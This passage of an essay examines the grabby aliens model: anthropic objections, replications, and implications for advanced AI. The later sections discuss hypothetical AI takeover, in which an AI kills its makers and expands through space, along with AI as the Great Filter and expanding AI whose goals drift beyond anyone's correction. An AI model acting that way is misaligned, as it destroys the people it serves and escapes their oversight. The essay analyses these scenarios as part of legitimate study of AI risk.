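The paper's argument resembles self-sampling, but it samples civilizations rather than individuals, so a civilization of a billion counts as much as one of a trillion. If we weight by population instead, a civilization that holds 100,000 galaxies, with only one Earth's worth of people in each, counts 100,000 times as much as ours. Almost everyone who ever lives would then belong to a grabby civilization, and we would need to explain why we don't. Lorec, in *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens*, objects that the model therefore fails to explain why any particular person is early, if the future aliens are numerous and sentient. Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, also argues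 against the hypothesis using anthropic reasoning, which is inference from the fact that we are here to observe anything.

The same difficulty appears in the doomsday argument. Carter, who devised the hard-steps model, helped originate this argument too. If you are a random pick from all the humans who will ever live, there is a 90 per cent chance that you are not in the first tenth to be born. So the total number of humans will probably be no more than about ten times the number born so far, which rules out a future spread over thousands of galaxies. Hanson rejects the doomsday argument, and Byrnes asks how anyone can reject it while treating humanity as a random draw from civilizations.

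One answer is to restrict the reference class to those who are still wondering whether they are alone. Haussler (2018) used such a class in *Odds for an enlightened rather than barren future*, three years before the grabby aliens paper. He divided the first half of the energy available for life in our group of galaxies into 100 equal parts and put humanity in the first. We had about a 1 per cent chance of being in that part if species go on wondering throughout, but our position is what we should expect if something soon ends the wondering. That favours an early end by about 100 to 1, before considering how plausible an early end was to begin with.

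But Haussler's explanation was that species already in contact across the galaxies tell each new species that others exist before it thinks to ask. Communication explains our date as well as conquest does, so even if we accept the random draw, our earliness is evidence for some kind of deadline and not for grabby aliens in particular. The choice of reference class is also rather convenient. A similar problem came up on LessWrong when one commenter proposed taking as given how long ago our civilization invented computers. Another asked why we shouldn't then take the age of the universe as given too, which would leave nothing to explain.

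### Replies from Hanson and a co-author

Hanson replied in the comments that people kept pointing out other ways in which humanity is unusual. He wrote that no theory can explain them all away, because we really are unusual in some ways. For each one, he said, we should look for a view that makes us less unusual, and accept that we may not find one.

This advice is sensible, but it doesn't answer the population objection, which is that the model explains one oddity by introducing another that may be larger. If we believe in grabby aliens because they make us typical, it matters whether they make us typical overall.

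One of Hanson's co-authors defended the random draw in terms of bets. In this thought experiment, each civilization records a guess about the distance to its nearest grabby neighbour, and the civilizations compare guesses when they eventually meet. The best policy is the one that would do well across all of them, and humanity should follow it too. This gives the draw a clear meaning without assuming that observers exist before they are assigned to planets. It also shows why one might count civilizations instead of people, since each civilization makes one guess. But betting on behalf of individuals would give a different answer.

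### Cook's replication

Tristan Cook ran the most thorough test, rebuilding the model and applying several anthropic rules. Under self-indication, he found that the part of the universe humanity could ever affect will almost certainly contain many grabby civilizations. The rule favours worlds with many civilizations like ours, and Cook assumes that at least 1 per cent of civilizations become grabby, so grabby civilizations fill those worlds. This result does not depend on humanity's early date.

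Under self-sampling with the paper's own reference class, Cook got the opposite result: he was about 85 per cent confident that there will be no grabby civilizations. His calculation allows for a simpler explanation of why we look typical: planets around long-lived stars are barren, so few civilizations would ever have arisen late. If one is certain that those planets can host advanced life, grabby civilizations become likely again. The dispute over red dwarfs therefore matters even to people who accept the random draw.

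A deadline also does less to make us typical than it seems to, because it explains our date but still leaves us on an unusually short-lived planet. Suppose planets became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and the deadline falls at 20 billion. A planet around a small star could use all 15 billion years, three times Earth's window of roughly 5 billion. With six hard steps, its chance of producing a civilization would be 3⁶, or 729, times Earth's.

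Cook also accused Hanson and colleagues of switching reference classes. They compare Earth with planets that have similar lifetimes when they estimate the number of hard steps from the time Earth has left, but they compare humanity with civilizations on planets of every lifetime when they argue that we are early. In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, a 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson praised Cook's analysis as careful but contested the criticism. Cook then accepted that there are other reasons to expect more than three hard steps, but stood by his objection.

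### Without the random draw

Premises 2 to 5 do not depend on whether humanity is typical. If grabby civilizations arise often enough, they will cut off later arrivals. The simulated pattern, in which early civilizations hold larger territories than late ones, does not depend on humanity being typical either.

Without the draw, nothing ties k to the present, so we cannot say how much of space is full or when a meeting would happen. We also lose the lower limit on expansion speed, because if the first grabby civilization were still 50 billion years away, our sky would be empty no matter how fast such civilizations expanded.

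Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, shows how much one can learn from a simpler model. The conjecture, named after Michael Hart and Frank Tipler, is that nobody else in our galaxy has ever launched self-replicating probes, since the probes would have had ample time to reach us. Kipping extends this to the whole universe. He thinks that Mills and colleagues have reduced the impact of the grabby aliens model by challenging the hard steps, so he leaves them out. In his model, new expansions begin at a constant rate per galaxy after some date, and the places they reach no longer produce observers like us, though those places need not look any different from outside.

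If civilizations can start expanding as early as 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe is already occupied even if only one galaxy in a million has produced an expanding civilization. Near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. So either such expansion is extraordinarily rare or much of the universe is already occupied. This conclusion doesn't assume that humanity is early.

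Kipping also needs anthropic reasoning to decide between the two. Self-sampling helps little if we know only that we live in an untouched region, because even a universe that is 99.9 per cent full has gaps, and people like us could live only in those gaps. Self-indication favours a universe about 63 per cent full, where civilizations arise often but still have room to do so. That calculation takes the present date as given, and Kipping warns that his model leaves out the ageing and death of stars, which any argument about the far future would need to include.

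## What the model implies about advanced AI

The video mentions AI only once, when it lists "some kind of AI" among the parts a von Neumann probe would need, along with a way to collect energy and the ability to manufacture things. Ascani doesn't discuss who would build this AI or what goals it would have. The sequel doesn't mention AI, but it connects the model to human survival, and the arguments about AI build on that connection.

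### Quiet civilizations per grabby one

Rational Animations uses R for the number of quiet civilizations per grabby one, and counts a civilization as quiet even if it later becomes grabby. If R is 100, one quiet civilization in 100 becomes grabby. Unless we know something that sets us apart, our chance of becoming grabby is also 1 in 100.

The model's other parameters fix the number of grabby civilizations, so each additional quiet one raises R, the ratio of quiet civilizations to grabby ones. This is why the sequel describes a message from aliens as very bad news. The message would suggest that civilizations like ours are common but hardly ever become grabby, and extinction is one likely reason.

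Hanson and colleagues work out how high R has to be before we should expect even one other quiet civilization in various places. These are their figures for six hard steps, grabby expansion at the speed of light and quiet civilizations that last a million years:

| Where the other quiet civilization is | R must exceed | Our chance of becoming grabby is then below |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere that its activity could be visible to us today | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
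| In our galaxy, at any time so far | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| In our galaxy, active now | 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

Slower expansion lowers these thresholds. At half the speed of light, each grabby civilization takes up an eighth as much volume, so there are eight times as many per galaxy. R then only has to exceed about 1,250 for our galaxy to have had one other quiet civilization at some point. At a third of the speed of light, the threshold is about 400.

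In the last row of the table, the sequel gives one million where the paper gives ten million. The paper's figure fits the model better. By the power law for six hard steps, only about one in 2,300 of all the civilizations born so far arose in the last million years, and multiplying 10,000 by 2,300 gives 23 million. The error doesn't change the sequel's conclusion, because a one-in-a-million chance of becoming grabby is also hopeless.

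One of the paper's authors asked his Twitter followers about humanity's prospects, and the median answer corresponded to an R of about 2.5, or a 40 per cent chance of becoming grabby. If that holds for civilizations in general, the expected number of other civilizations that have ever existed in our galaxy is 2.5 divided by 10,000, or 1/4,000. The sequel tells viewers to choose between humanity having a good chance and our galaxy having other civilizations.

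The self-indication assumption, which favours worlds with many observers like us, makes the outlook worse. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) apply it to q, the fraction of civilizations at our stage that go on to expand across the cosmos (equal to 1/R). They find that we should divide the prior probability of each value of q by q, because a low q leaves room for many more civilizations like ours. Somebody who starts out thinking q is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 200 should end up 99 per cent confident of the lower value.

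The same reasoning favours slow expansion, and much more strongly. If we start with equal odds on top speeds of 10 and 90 per cent of the speed of light, we should become about 99.9 per cent confident of the slower one. A perfect search of the sky that found nobody would cancel the shift towards slower speeds but not the shift in q. Olson and Ord suggest a test of their reasoning. If fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, that counts against the reasoning and so against its pessimistic conclusion about survival.

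They also conclude that every independent danger that all civilizations face becomes more likely. This is true only of dangers that prevent expansion. An AI that kills its makers and then spreads through space counts towards q as a success. Similarly, R measures the chance that something expands from Earth, which may not be the chance that humans survive.

### Could AI be the Great Filter?

Hanson wrote on his blog that the disaster ahead of us, if there is one, "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". The LessWrong post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* develops this into an argument about unfriendly AI (UFAI), meaning AI whose goals are bad for humans. An AI capable of wiping out its makers would presumably go on to gather resources from other stars. We would then see it, or it would already have wiped us out. Since neither has happened, AI takeover can't be what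 usually happens to civilizations like ours.

Suppose 1,000 civilizations within view had reached our stage, and each had a one in ten chance of producing an AI that expanded visibly. The chance of seeing none of these AIs would be 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. Since we see none, either far fewer civilizations reached our stage or expanding AI is much rarer. The more confident we are that the Great Filter lies ahead, the less we should expect AI takeover to be the main danger, and vice versa.

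One commenter objected that an AI might expand at almost the speed of light, so nobody would see it before it arrived. Another replied that many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so if such AIs were common, one should have reached us long ago. The grabby aliens model is consistent with both points. An empty sky is weak evidence against very fast expanders, but our existence limits how common they can have been so far.

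A better objection is that an AI could destroy a civilization without outliving it, or could have no goals beyond its own solar system. The astronomer Michael Garrett has proposed that AI is the filter, ending or destabilising civilizations before they have settled more than one planet. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) discusses his proposal. The empty sky is not evidence against it if no machine is left to expand.

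We can also infer less about our own danger from the argument than it seems. The hard steps in the grabby aliens model put much of the filter behind us. If almost no planet gets as far as ours, what we see in the sky is very weak evidence about what happens next, and AI could still be very likely to kill us. The post allows for this possibility. A commenter from the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, added that he and his colleagues had always thought unfriendly AI made the Great Filter harder to explain.

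Other writers have drawn stronger conclusions. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that unless we are unique, something must stop civilizations from growing without limit, which is hard to reconcile with an AI that consumes everything. But the hard-steps model implies that we are very nearly unique in the part of the universe we can see. *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* doesn't choose between the two possibilities in its title. A commenter thought even this was too strong, because any Great Filter involves something surprising, and the surprise might be that colonizing space is harder than our best guess suggests.

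### Expansion that nobody can see

The argument that AI cannot be the filter assumes that an expanding AI is easy to see, as does the grabby aliens model. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (June 2026) rejects this assumption. Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher with a doctorate in mathematical economics, wrote the paper and used ChatGPT and Claude to help draft it and survey the literature.

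His "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry" is the stage at which AI can run, repair and extend industry away from the home planet with little help from living beings. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from it. After that, launching probes would take relatively little energy. A 10-kilogram probe at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would supply a probe for every star system within 100 light-years. If each probe built two or three more, there could be a million to a billion of them within a few million years.

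The astronomer Sergey Popov had argued a month earlier that a rational AI would see no point in a galactic empire, since the motives for one are mostly prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that it would still want backups in case of a disaster at home. These could be small machines that hibernate for long periods, use little power and leave living worlds alone. We would probably not notice them from another star.

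If expansion looks like this, an empty sky doesn't show that nobody is expanding. A more serious consequence, which Ivliev does not draw, is that the model no longer explains why we are early. Machines that leave living worlds alone don't stop new civilizations from arising there, so they don't set the deadline that the explanation depends on.

Ivliev nevertheless concludes that no old civilization close enough to reach us got to this stage, because its probes should be here by now. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with his claim that the probes would be small and inactive, since, as he acknowledges, searches for such objects in the solar system have barely begun.

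### What an expanding AI would control

In the sequel's estimate, which assumes six hard steps and uses our date of arrival, our descendants will take between 10,000 and 100 million galaxies before they meet anyone. Most of these galaxies are small, because the model counts any clump of more than a million stars as a galaxy. The average one has about 100 million stars, a thousandth as many as the Milky Way, so the range is equivalent to between ten and 100,000 Milky Ways.

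If an AI or a society run by AI leaves Earth, its goals could determine what happens in all of that space. Olson and Ord point out that a single actor could start the process for the cost of the first spacecraft. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. It lists races to grab resources in space among the resulting challenges and warns that some decisions made in that period will be hard to reverse.

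This argument requires the original goals to last, but they might not. In the grabby aliens paper, Hanson and colleagues expect selection for fast spreading to drive expansion, and the same selection could act on an AI's descendants over hundreds of millions of years. Signals between distant regions would take millions of years, so nobody could easily correct a branch whose goals had drifted. An AI might copy its goals far more accurately than a living species can, but nobody knows whether it could do so for that long while competing with copies of itself that spread faster.

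The amount of territory we could settle is also a poor reason to hurry. Naudé, an economist at RWTH Aachen University who lists grabby aliens among his paper's keywords, recommends accelerating the development of AI as a precaution, and one of his two arguments is a "Galactic Colonization Imperative". But if we would meet other expanding civilizations in a billion years, starting ten years later would lose us at most about 3 parts in 100 million of our territory. A very small improvement in the AI's safety would be worth more than that.

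### If others would take the space anyway

The sequel ends with a joke about aliens finding our ruins, which raises a serious point for people who want to prevent human extinction mainly for the sake of the long-run future. In an otherwise empty universe, extinction would leave all the space we might have settled unused forever. If there are grabby aliens, they will take most of it instead. If what they do with it has some value, the long-run future gives us less reason to prioritize preventing extinction than it would in an empty universe, though Rational Animations doesn't draw this conclusion.

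Suppose a galaxy settled by our descendants is worth 10, one settled by aliens is worth 6, and aliens would eventually settle nine tenths of the galaxies we leave unsettled. Our extinction then reduces the expected value of each galaxy by 10 − 0.9 × 6, or 4.6, less than half the loss in a universe without aliens. Improving our descendants' values so that each galaxy they settle is worth 12 adds 2 per galaxy whether or not aliens exist. The existence of aliens therefore makes work on values more important relative to work on survival.

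AI takeover differs from other kinds of extinction because an AI that kills us and expands also keeps aliens out of the galaxies it takes. If its goals are worthless, the loss is the full 10. By these numbers, such a takeover is more than twice as bad as a plague that kills everyone but leaves the galaxies to aliens.

The argument's weak point is the figure of 6, because we know nothing about what aliens value. If the true figure is close to zero, extinction would be as great a loss as in an empty universe. Aliens may also lose control of their own AIs. The argument is therefore least persuasive to the people most worried about AI, because anyone who thinks AI takeover is the normal outcome, and that it is worthless, should expect most neighbouring civilizations to be worthless too.

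The average loss from extinction also depends on how likely grabby aliens are. Someone who accepted Cook's self-sampling result and was 85 per cent confident that there will be no grabby aliens would put that loss at about 9.2, so survival would remain almost as high a priority. None of this reduces the loss to the people who are alive when extinction happens.

### Expanders without minds

Two commenters on the video's script suggested that grabby civilizations might not be conscious. One was trying to defend the model against the population objection. If the expanders are efficient replicators that feel nothing, they prevent later civilizations from arising without adding any observers, and our position is ordinary again. The other suggested that this could happen because simpler things may spread faster, so the most successful expanders would be machines that do nothing except make more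 probes.

This works only if almost no grabby civilizations are conscious. Suppose each grabby civilization has 100,000 galaxies, with one Earth's worth of people in each galaxy, and there are R quiet civilizations of Earth's size for every grabby one. Quiet civilizations then contain most of the observers only if fewer than R in 100,000 grabby ones are conscious. That limit is one in 1,000 if R is 100, and one in 40,000 if R is 2.5, the figure from the Twitter poll.

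Nobody has shown that consciousness slows expansion at all, let alone so reliably. The suggestion about machines' inner lives is based on counting observers, without any evidence about minds. It is also grim for us, because if the same rule applies to Earth, whatever expands from here will almost certainly be unconscious. In the discussion of AI as the Great Filter, a commenter compared this outcome to *Blindsight*, Peter Watts's novel about intelligent aliens with no consciousness, and said it sounded like extinction to him.

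### Hanson and the channel on AI risk

Hanson is sceptical that AI will end in disaster. In 2008 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, who thought that one AI might improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected many systems to improve gradually, with none far ahead. In a 2023 Quillette essay he opposed a moratorium on AI and proposed that we think of AIs as our descendants, arguing that their values will differ from ours, as would those of distant human generations. On this view, an AI that expands from Earth could be humanity's continuation, and the model need not distinguish the two.

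Around the same time, people on Twitter were joking about grabby aliens and AI risk. Caldwell reproduces a post of 28 March 2023 that calls becoming the grabby aliens "humanity's birthright". In another, from 6 April, someone smokes a strain of cannabis named after existential AI risk and realises that "we are the grabby aliens", while a friend paces about wanting to bomb the data centres. The week before, Yudkowsky had written in Time that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike.

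Rational Animations has since moved much closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Hanson's. Its video *The King and the Golem*, released on 8 November 2024, animates a short story by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?*, released on 2 May 2025, traces a path from today's chatbots to AI that improves itself and becomes vastly smarter than all of humanity combined. Frost and Miotti, who wrote the script with feedback from the campaign group ControlAI, argue that such AI poses a significant risk of extinction. Their argument relies on AI speeding up its own development, a step that Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about in 2008.

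Rational Animations' *AI could be a tool for global control* (6 December 2025) covers AI misuse and accidents, including cyberattacks on infrastructure and help with biological weapons. Such disasters could ruin a civilization without leaving an AI that expands, so unlike the takeover in the May video, they could be part of the Great Filter.
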